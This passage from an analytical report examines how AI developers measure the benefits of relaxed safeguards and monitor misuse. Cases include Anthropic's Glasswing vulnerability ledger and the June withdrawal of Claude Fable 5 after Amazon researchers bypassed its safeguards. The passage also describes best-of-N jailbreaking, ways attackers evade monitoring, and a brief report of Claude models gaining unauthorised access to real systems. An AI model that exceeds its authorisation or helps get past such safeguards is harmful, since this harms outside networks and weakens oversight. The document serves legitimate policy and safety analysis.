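VulnCheck also treats the 1,654 findings marked as duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the number reflects poor sorting and is almost no evidence about what outsiders have found. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) gives better evidence for VulnCheck's concern. It identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched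 before Anthropic reported them, so Glasswing added nothing in those cases.

VulnCheck's claims about quality are better supported. Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts flaws that were already known or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had nine left to assess. Curl is heavily tested and may not be typical, but false reports take up time that maintainers need to fix real flaws.

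VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen notes, so it has a commercial reason to publish a sharp headline, but its review relies mostly on numbers that Anthropic chose to collect and publish. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a ledger and for lowering three of its totals in November when it found duplicates. But Anthropic decides which projects to scan, which findings to review first and what counts as a patch, and there is no ledger for the partners' own software. An auditor with confidential access to partners' records could check the 129,000 figure without making anyone's software flaws public.

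### The chain from a flaw to a prevented attack

Even a perfect count of patches would not measure the harm prevented, which is the benefit that developers cite when they relax a restriction. Finding a flaw prevents harm only if someone confirms and patches it, users install the patch, and an attacker would otherwise have exploited the flaw.

| Step | Anthropic's open-source count, 2 November 2026 | Why the benefit may still not follow |
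|---|---|---|
| Flaw found | 37,966 suspected flaws | It may not be real, or attackers may be unable to reach it |
| Flaw confirmed | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed by outside firms | Maintainers may never fix it |
| Flaw patched | 629 | Users may not install the patch |
| Patch installed | No count on the dashboard | Attackers may never have wanted this flaw, or may use another |
| Attack prevented | No count on the dashboard | This is the benefit itself |

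Every row before the last is a surrogate measure, like tumour shrinkage in a trial of a drug meant to extend life. Later steps make better surrogates because less can go wrong after them. Anthropic makes a similar point on its dashboard, calling patches a more reliable proxy for impact than confirmed flaws but warning that users may not have installed the patches widely.

Patches come much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier and less capable model, found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview.

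This is one of the few field results that approximate marginal uplift, because it compares the restricted model with a weaker one on versions of the same program. The result also reaches the third step of the chain, and browsers usually update themselves, which helps with the fourth. The comparison would be stronger if Mozilla had spent equal time and money on both models, and if Anthropic had reported the severity of the 271 flaws.

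Fast patching doesn't always need a restricted model, however. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. Open-source maintainers had by then patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, most of them presumably found by the more powerful Mythos Preview. The number of patches therefore seems to depend at least as much on who is available to write them as on which model found the flaws. But the two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty, and Anthropic acknowledges that public models miss the most sophisticated ones.

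Microsoft's figures are larger and harder to interpret. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that the company fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. Microsoft was a Glasswing launch partner, but it could also use other companies' models and its own, so the total doesn't show how many fixes depended on restricted access. Every customer must then install the patches, and some will test them first. Exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to a finding by Moody's, the credit rating company, that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

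Anthropic has offered one example for the last step. At a partner bank, Mythos Preview helped detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account. This example is more relevant to ΔB than thousands of suspected flaws because it is a prevented attack with a known dollar value. But a single case can't establish a rate, and the bank might have caught the fraud with a public model or a phone call.

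### Whether faster discovery could help attackers

A flaw is most dangerous after someone discovers it and before everyone has patched it. An undiscovered flaw is fairly safe, though less so than one that everybody has patched. A thief might steal a developer's list of unpatched flaws. Attackers can also work backwards from a patch and attack users who haven't installed it. Publication deadlines add to the risk because the details may come out before any patch exists.

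Suppose attackers would independently find and exploit a flaw with probability r if nobody reported it. If somebody does report it, maintainers fix it before the details become public with probability p. If they don't, attackers exploit the published flaw with probability d. Assuming for simplicity that a fixed flaw is harmless, reporting reduces exploitation only if

r > (1 − p) × d

If d is 10% (an invented number) and maintainers fix 12% of flaws in time, then r has to be above 8.8%. If they fix 90% in time, r only has to be above 1%. So the same scanning programme could protect users of well-staffed projects and endanger users of neglected ones.

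So far, Anthropic has limited this danger by withholding details. The ledger identifies each unpublished flaw only by a hash, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check the details later. The company has also kept some serious flaws private past its 90-day deadline.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made on or after 1 January 2027. Maintainers of the overdue projects get another 30 days before Anthropic publishes. Anthropic says different people and models increasingly find the same flaws, so secrecy protects users for less time. In the inequality, this means r is rising. The argument is sound if r has risen enough, but Anthropic gave no rediscovery rate. A shorter deadline will also lower p unless maintainers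 get faster. Anthropic offers them patches where it can, and exempts flaws that take longer to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure.

National and global statistics do not settle whether attackers are gaining. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), public databases had recorded over 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that attackers still exploited about 1.4%. A steady percentage of twice as many flaws implies twice as many exploited flaws, roughly 1,400 instead of fewer than 700.

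Defenders' discoveries may not have caused the increase, because attackers have AI models too, and the flaws they find also end up in the databases once someone notices the attack. Twice as many exploited flaws also doesn't mean twice as many victims, since attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against a million home routers.

VulnCheck's narrower figure is also ambiguous. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the CVE catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two, or 0.45%. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers. It could equally mean that maintainers fixed the dangerous flaws in time. The difference from the usual rate of 1.4% could also be luck, since at that rate a set of 442 would contain two or fewer exploited flaws about one time in 20. For the two exploited flaws, it matters a great deal whether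 attackers struck before Anthropic's report, between the report and the patch, or after the patch.

### How to show that access prevented attacks

Because Anthropic admitted organisations in stages, researchers could compare early members with those still waiting. About 50 organisations had access from April, and about 150 more became eligible in June. If access helps, the number of serious flaws fixed per month should rise in the April group after April, and in the June group only after it joins. A rise in both groups at the same time would suggest another cause, such as a better public model.

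Two features of Glasswing weaken this comparison. The April group was mostly technology companies with big security teams, while the June group included water and power suppliers, so the two might have followed different trends anyway. Researchers could check this with data from before April. The gap between the groups was also only eight weeks, which is long enough to compare fixes but too short to compare attacks. Anthropic could reduce both problems at its next expansion by admitting equally qualified applicants in random order, several months apart.

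For open-source software, researchers could match each scanned project with an unscanned one of similar age, size, programming language and popularity, then compare how many flaws attackers exploit before a patch exists. This is a better measure than the number of recorded vulnerabilities, which scanning raises even as it makes the software safer. But such attacks are rare. Suppose the unscanned projects had 20 in a year and the scanned ones had ten. Even if scanning had no effect, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in ten. Proving even a halving of these attacks might therefore take several years of data, or thousands more projects.

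A third approach is to use Anthropic's ledger to see whether attackers later find the same flaws. Each hash commits Anthropic to a flaw's details before it publishes them. Researchers could follow the roughly 5,000 flaws that the ledger doesn't mark as fixed and count those that attackers exploit before a patch arrives. Suppose attackers exploited 25 of them, or 0.5%, in a year. At that rate, the 629 patches would have prevented attackers from exploiting about three flaws.

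The figure of three is invented, but it shows how to turn a count of patches into an estimate of ΔB, given an estimate of the damage per exploited flaw. The result would be too low if maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first, and too high if other people would soon have found and fixed the same flaws, as happened with the 18 that Garrity identified. To correct for the overestimate, Anthropic could scan the same versions of the code with a public model and subtract the flaws that model also finds. Independent researchers should also save dated copies of the ledger, because Anthropic updates it in batches and some of its commitment dates are earlier than the day the hash first appeared.

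Overlapping discoveries would also help estimate how many flaws remain, the number missing from Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If one team finds 500 flaws in a program, another finds 200, and 20 are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 500 × 200 / 20, or 5,000. Teams that use similar AI models will tend to find the same flaws, which makes this estimate too low. The estimate would still give a developer some idea of whether more searching is likely to favour defenders soon or only after thousands more patches.

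### Biodefence

Biodefence has very little comparable data. No public record follows the work of GPT-Rosalind's early users from an AI-assisted idea to a countermeasure in use. The Glasswing ledger has at least begun to do this for software. Biodefence also requires more steps between idea and benefit. A promising vaccine design has to succeed in the laboratory and in clinical trials, a manufacturer has to produce it, and people have to receive it before it can prevent infections. If no outbreak occurs, the vaccine's effect on infections may never be visible.

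DNA order screening is the most promising place to start. With the companies' agreement, testers could submit disguised orders for dangerous sequences before and after a screening firm gets relaxed access, and count how many the firm catches. They would also need to count the harmless orders it wrongly stops. The result would still be a surrogate measure, since most real customers are not attackers. But testers could have it within weeks, and it would measure a defence at the point where an attacker has to get past it.

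## Monitoring for misuse after access widens

Patches leave a public trace, but people who misuse a model try to hide what they do. Trials are too small to reveal serious misuse, so a developer still has to look for it among its real users. Medicine has the same problem with rare side effects, which may appear only after a very large number of people have used a product. Regulators and manufacturers look for these effects through postmarket surveillance, the monitoring of a drug or vaccine once it is in use.

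### Passive reports and active searches

The simplest kind of surveillance relies on people to report problems. In the United States, doctors, manufacturers and parents can report any health problem that follows a vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). This is cheap and can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. But many cases go unreported, and many reported problems have nothing to do with the vaccine. VAERS also doesn't count how many people received each vaccine, so nobody can calculate a rate from its reports alone.

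Active surveillance searches the health records of a known population. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run with large healthcare organisations since 1990, links vaccination records to hospital and clinic visits so researchers can compare how often vaccinated and unvaccinated people fall ill. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a similar system, Sentinel, for drugs and other medical products. Participating insurers and health systems keep their own records, run a program that the FDA sends them, and return summary counts.

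RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, shows how the two kinds work together. In trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one of about 4,600 in the comparison group developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and the FDA licensed the vaccine in August 1998.

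By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, 12 of them within a week of a dose. The CDC estimated that, with about 1.5 million doses given, 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition within a week of a dose by chance, so the reports alone showed no excess. Investigators still took them seriously because VAERS misses many cases and because most of the infants had fallen ill after their first dose. Early data from a health plan in northern California and from Minnesota also suggested an increased risk, although the numbers were small. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine on 16 July, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

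Later studies estimated the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the original trials would have produced about one extra case, too few to settle the question. The trials of the next two rotavirus vaccines each enrolled more than 60,000 infants.

Surveillance led to action on RotaShield within a year of licensing, but action on rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, took far longer. The FDA approved rofecoxib in 1999. In November 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients reported four to five times as many heart attacks with rofecoxib as with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The FDA changed the drug's label in 2002, but Merck kept selling it until September 2004, when another trial found about twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes with rofecoxib as with a placebo. FDA researcher David Graham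 and colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The warning was public for almost four years. It didn't lead to withdrawal because there was a possible harmless explanation and nobody promptly ran the trial that would have tested it. Whenever AI developers ban more accounts, they can similarly explain the increase by saying that their detection has improved. That may well be true, and they can check by running the old detection system on the new traffic.

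### Checking the data repeatedly

Active surveillance is most useful if someone checks the data often, but frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If researchers test at the usual 5% level ten times at even intervals, they have about a 19% chance of finding a harm that doesn't exist. Sequential testing uses a stricter threshold, set in advance, to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole period.

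The Vaccine Safety Datalink has used a version called the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT. Let c be the number of cases so far and μ the number expected if the product is acceptably safe. Whenever c is greater than μ, researchers calculate

LLR = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) compares how well the acceptable rate explains the data with how well the best-fitting higher rate does. Because the test uses the best-fitting rate, researchers don't have to guess the size of the risk beforehand. They raise an alarm as soon as the LLR reaches the boundary.

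Suppose a developer accepts a rate of one detected serious misuse per 2,000 account-years. With 10,000 approved accounts, it would expect five cases a year at that rate. If it plans to monitor for two years, the boundary is a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) of about 3.47.

| Time since the relaxation | Cases expected at the acceptable rate | Cases that raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.25 | 6 |
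| 6 months | 2.5 | 8 |
| 1 year | 5 | 12 |
| 2 years | 10 | 20 |

A developer that checked only once, after a year, could set its alarm threshold at 10 cases. Checking continuously raises the threshold to 12 but lets the developer act within months if misuse is very common. A moderate problem takes much longer to detect. If the true rate were twice the acceptable one, the developer would expect 10 cases in the first year, and the alarm would probably come after that year had ended.

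A warning from monitoring doesn't have to lead to a product's withdrawal. The Datalink's frequent checks found more seizures after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox than after separate injections. The difference was about one extra fever-related seizure per 2,300 doses. In February 2008, the CDC's vaccine advisers stopped preferring the combined vaccine, but doctors could still use it.

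The test suits harms that a developer can tolerate a few times. It would make no sense to wait for a sixth engineered epidemic.

### What a clean record proves

The developer will probably find no serious misuse in the first year of a relaxation. The rule of three, which gave the 3/n limits for safeguard tests, also applies here. If the true rate is p per account-year, the chance of no cases in n account-years is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if n account-years pass without a case, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

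To show that misuse is below one per 1,000 account-years, a developer needs about 3,000 account-years with no detected misuse. It needs 6,000 if it detects only half of all misuse, and 30,000 if it detects a tenth. One detected case in n account-years raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, but a single case in 3,000 account-years would not prove that the rate was above one in 1,000.

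A developer rarely knows what share of misuse its monitoring detects, but it could estimate this by having volunteers at customer firms stage misuse. If monitoring caught 12 of 20 staged cases, the true share could plausibly be as low as 36%, in which case the developer would need about 8,300 account-years with no detected misuse. Real attackers may also be harder to catch than volunteers.

Field data alone cannot show that a catastrophic risk is acceptably low, because it would take too many account-years. Showing that the rate of harm is below one in a million account-years takes three million account-years without an incident, or 300 years with 10,000 accounts. Showing that it is below the break-even rate from the earlier example, about one epidemic per 400 million account-years, would take 1.2 billion. A developer therefore has to rely on threat models and on tests of its vetting and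 safeguards.

Even in computer security, it takes a lot of data to show that misuse is rare. Project Glasswing's two waves of members had at most about 57 organisation-years of access between them by the end of August. Even if none of them misused Claude Mythos Preview in that time, the misuse rate could still be as high as about 5% per organisation-year. Each organisation may have many users, so the record per user could be much stronger, but Anthropic would have to publish the number of users to show this.

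The rule also assumes that the recorded accounts resemble those the developer wants to draw conclusions about. Three thousand clean account-years at banks and software companies are weak evidence about freelance researchers. Short observation periods can also mislead. A developer could reach 3,000 account-years by observing 36,000 accounts for a month, but would miss an employee who turns dishonest in the second year.

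### What developers watch

Anthropic and OpenAI use active surveillance, meaning that their systems search traffic for signs of misuse instead of waiting for complaints. To find an attack that spans many requests, a system has to keep those requests long enough to compare them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits hundreds of rewordings of the same request, each of which may look unremarkable alone, until one gets through.

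Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has generally required organisations that use its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. Approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated system flags possible harm, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

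Thirty days is long enough to catch a burst of jailbreak attempts but short for tracing harm back to its source. A company may not discover a break-in until months later, and a biological attack could take at least as long to prepare. By then, Anthropic will have deleted the attacker's conversations unless something in them looked suspicious. Medical researchers can search years of records when they suspect a new side effect. A developer could get closer to that ability, with less loss of privacy, by keeping only digital fingerprints of the exploit code its models write and comparing them with code that investigators recover from victims. Attackers could defeat exact fingerprints by editing the code, though some probably wouldn't.

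Many banks and other regulated companies could not accept the 30-day rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative designed with more than 100 customers. The company planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. The systems send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate.

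This resembles Sentinel, where insurers also keep their own records. But Sentinel's partners send their counts to the FDA, while Anthropic's description includes no duty for customers to report what they find. The arrangement should work well when a thief is using a bank's key, because the bank wants to know and has a security team to respond. It works badly if the people who receive the flag are the ones misusing the model, which could easily happen at a small penetration-testing firm. Customers could report the number of flags and confirmed cases each month without revealing any conversations.

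Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. The exemption extends to trusted access. Members of the Cyber Verification Program must normally accept retention, but exempt organisations can use every model in the programme without retention for internal work. So some users with loosened safeguards are also monitored less for patterns over time. Many of these organisations probably have good internal controls, but Anthropic cannot count their account-years as clean if it had no way to detect slow misuse. It should leave those account-years out of n or assume a lower detection rate for them.

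OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previews Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across related interactions without letting staff see the content. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, projects without data retention generally have to use this system to get Daybreak Red access through the API. The same page says that API access to GPT-6 Cyber works by default only from network addresses the customer has listed in advance, which makes a stolen key much less useful. OpenAI opened the Daybreak tiers in August while still working on improved monitoring, which it planned to add in the following weeks. If detection improved after access widened, an increase in cases over the same period could reflect more misuse, better detection, or both.

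Developers can also respond to a suspicious account without closing it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This is useful because most flags on vetted accounts will probably be wrong. Suppose ten of 10,000 approved users are malicious, and monitoring flags 90% of them and 2% of the honest ones. Nine of the roughly 209 flags would be correct. Banning everyone flagged would cut off about 200 defenders, whereas stricter refusals would inconvenience them until someone had reviewed their accounts. However, a malicious user may notice the stricter refusals and move to another account.

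Choosing what to flag is harder for vetted users than for the public. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. They scored each account's risk by who the user appeared to be, how much the model had contributed and how much harm was done or possible. The best marker of a high score was lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Only 54 of the accounts had used Claude for it.

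But authorised penetration testers also move laterally through networks every week. Anthropic has approved this as part of the work in Red Team Access, so there it is weak evidence of whether a user is malicious. It is more informative to know whether the network's owner agreed to the test. A developer could check this by comparing the addresses under attack with a list the tester registered beforehand, which would also catch honest testers who had strayed out of scope.

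### Misuse and unauthorised access in 2026

The clearest report of unapproved people using a restricted model concerns Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says that a small group in a private Discord channel guessed the model's web address and reached it on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group based its guess partly on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

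According to the same reporting, the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg's story came out about two weeks later. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems, and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The incident suggests that careful vetting of Glasswing's members offered little protection against people who got in through a supplier, though none of this establishes that anyone was harmed.

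Unauthorised access is worth counting separately from serious misuse because it is likely to be more common, so a developer can learn from it sooner. Every case is also a failure of the controls that trusted access depends on, even if no attack follows.

The best-documented misuse involves less restricted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, although one case of illicit distillation (training one model on another's answers) involved a model of that class.

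This is mildly reassuring about Mythos. The record is short, since Fable 5 came out only in June and Anthropic suspended it that month. It also doesn't show how often vetted users misbehave. Until October, the Cyber Verification Program loosened safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, which are among the models the attackers used. Anthropic could resolve this by reporting how many banned accounts in each tier belong to verified members.

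Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, stole AI keys from one victim and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The seven-day limit that Anthropic now sets for keys in Defense Access would have limited that use to a week at most, unless the thieves could also steal the replacement keys.

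One of the attackers also claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, this person could have shown a real record of responsible research. Anthropic invites bug bounty hunters to apply for Defense Access. Applicants must also prove their identity, but an identity check would not reveal a criminal who hasn't been caught. The case doesn't show that such people are common among applicants, only that someone with good credentials can also commit serious crimes.

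A model can also harm outsiders when no user is malicious. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Monitoring only for malicious users would miss this harm, so a developer should also count cases in which the model exceeded its authorisation.

### Why misuse is harder to count than side effects

Unlike drug side effects, attackers can adapt to being monitored. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. Attackers can also evade a developer's monitoring by splitting work between accounts or moving the riskiest steps to an open-weight model. A detection rate measured in January may therefore be too high by June, so the developer has to keep staging misuse to check how much it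 still detects.

Medical regulators can also link exposure to harm more easily than AI developers can. The Vaccine Safety Datalink has records of who received a vaccine and who later went to hospital. A developer has detailed records of what its model did, but the harm usually happens on someone else's network, so the developer may know that a user wrote an exploit and never learn whether it worked. The victim knows about the break-in but not which model, if any, the attacker used.

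To link break-ins to model use, breached companies or their investigators would have to send developers evidence such as malicious code and attack times. Developers could then search their records for matches and report how many of the investigated break-ins involved their models. This would be the closest equivalent to searching hospital records, though it would miss attackers who used several models or hid their activity well.

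Published threat reports are closer to VAERS, because they describe cases without giving the size of the population they came from. Guru and colleagues studied 832 of the accounts Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The company chose these accounts because it had enough detail about their techniques. If they had been all the malicious accounts in a population of one million account-years, the rate would have been about one per 1,200 account-years. In a population of 50 million, it would have been about one per 60,000. If the break-even rate is one per 10,000, the first rate could support tightening the safeguards and the second could support loosening them.

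Trends are also hard to interpret without denominators. The share of those accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They think attackers are doing more dangerous work with AI, but accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The share would also rise if the number of low-risk users fell while the number of dangerous ones stayed the same. A quarterly table of active accounts, bans and confirmed serious cases would resolve most of these questions and reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker.

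### What the law requires developers to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They also include some losses of control over a model, and unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury.

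Most misuse of trusted access would fall outside these definitions. The Discord group's use of Mythos Preview, as reported, involved neither the model's weights nor any injury. An ordinary ransomware attack by an approved user would probably not qualify either, because it would do far less than $1 billion in damage.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower bar, requiring developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, gives developers two days to report such a disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require reports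 of safety incidents within 72 hours.

Drug companies have wider reporting duties than AI developers. In the United States, they must report every serious and unexpected side effect they learn of within 15 days, even if they doubt that the drug caused it. The international format for their periodic safety reports also includes an estimate of how many patients have taken the drug. California's and the EU's incident rules don't require AI developers to report the equivalent, which would be the number of account-years over which they counted misuse.

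## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Monitoring protects people only if someone acts on the findings. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release because researchers had found a way past the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a wider safety margin than any of its earlier models, so the withdrawal did not reverse a relaxation. But the government and the company faced the same decisions as in any reversal, with no agreed procedure for making them.

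### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of Project Glasswing members. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), testers inside and outside the company, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

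Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and hosts its models, so Jassy's warning would be hard to dismiss as an attempt to hurt a rival.

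At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

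Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Even a company with verified accounts would have struggled to comply by blocking only foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig points out that requests also reach a model through other companies' internal tools and automated agents, and that a foreign employee of an American customer may use it without logging in to Anthropic's service.

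Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the recipients as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer, as did some Glasswing members, including those outside the United States.

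### The dispute over marginal uplift

The directive gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic said that evening that officials had offered only verbal evidence and that it had to infer which report had prompted the order. It said the technique had found a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5, the company's Opus 4.8 and other weaker models also found the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight models the company tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to the Mythos class, which means there was no marginal uplift.

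This is the right comparison, but it covers only the outputs in Amazon's report. The risk depends on what else the technique could have produced, and researchers often demonstrate a bypass on an easy example. The same request might reveal a trivial flaw in one program and a flaw that only Fable 5 could find in another. A classifier can't predict which kind of flaw will turn up before the model has examined the program. The flaws were already known, so some of the models may have remembered them from training, which would make the comparison weak evidence about unknown flaws.

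A more informative test would use the reported technique to try to get Fable 5 to find 60 flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot. If Fable 5 found none, then by the rule of three we could be 95% confident that the technique's success rate on such flaws is below 5%. Anthropic may have run something like this before concluding that the technique exposed no unique capability, but its account gives no figures.

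Anthropic also described the work the technique unlocked as routine, defensive and inside the safety margin. That description fits the flaw-finding better than the exploit. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block. Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find counted as low-risk dual use, which the classifiers blocked only in part. Exploit development counted as high-risk dual use, which Anthropic intended to block for everyone. So at least one output in Amazon's report seems to belong to a category Anthropic intended to block, even if weaker models could have written the same code.

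The government has said much less in public. According to Bove, it cited national security and a fear that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. He also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. None of this addresses Anthropic's comparison with weaker models.

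The government still had reasonable grounds for caution. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and Anthropic itself considered the model behind the safeguards better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A narrow bypass could have been the first sign of a broad one. The government could undo a suspension but not a leaked exploit, so waiting for information had value. But this argument supports a short pause to run a specific test, and the directive did not name a test.

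The bypass also doesn't explain the suspension of Mythos 5. Its users already had looser safeguards by design, so a way past Fable's safeguards gave them little new. The government may have worried about foreign access to Mythos 5 for other reasons, but the reported bypass was hardly evidence for them. The danger of a bypass didn't depend on the user's nationality either, since an American criminal could use the same technique. The government chose to use export controls, and that choice determined who lost access more than the evidence did.

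Anthropic could probably have counted the accounts that had used the technique and checked what they did with the results. It generally kept Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, and on 12 June it had only three days of traffic to search. Use by Amazon's researchers alone would have supported a narrow response, while use by dozens of unknown accounts against other people's software would have supported the government's position. Anthropic said that nobody had disclosed to it a worrying jailbreak that led to harm, but its published accounts don't mention such a search.

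Anthropic's broader objection was that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every developer from releasing new ones. Later tests make this plausible. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models in July to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* refers to a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks. A government that applied the June standard consistently would have had to withdraw all of Fable's main competitors.

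But AI Frontiers also argues that narrow jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk subjects. A jailbreak that worked only for attacks on one brand of industrial controller could still help an attacker cut off a city's water.

### The repair and its cost

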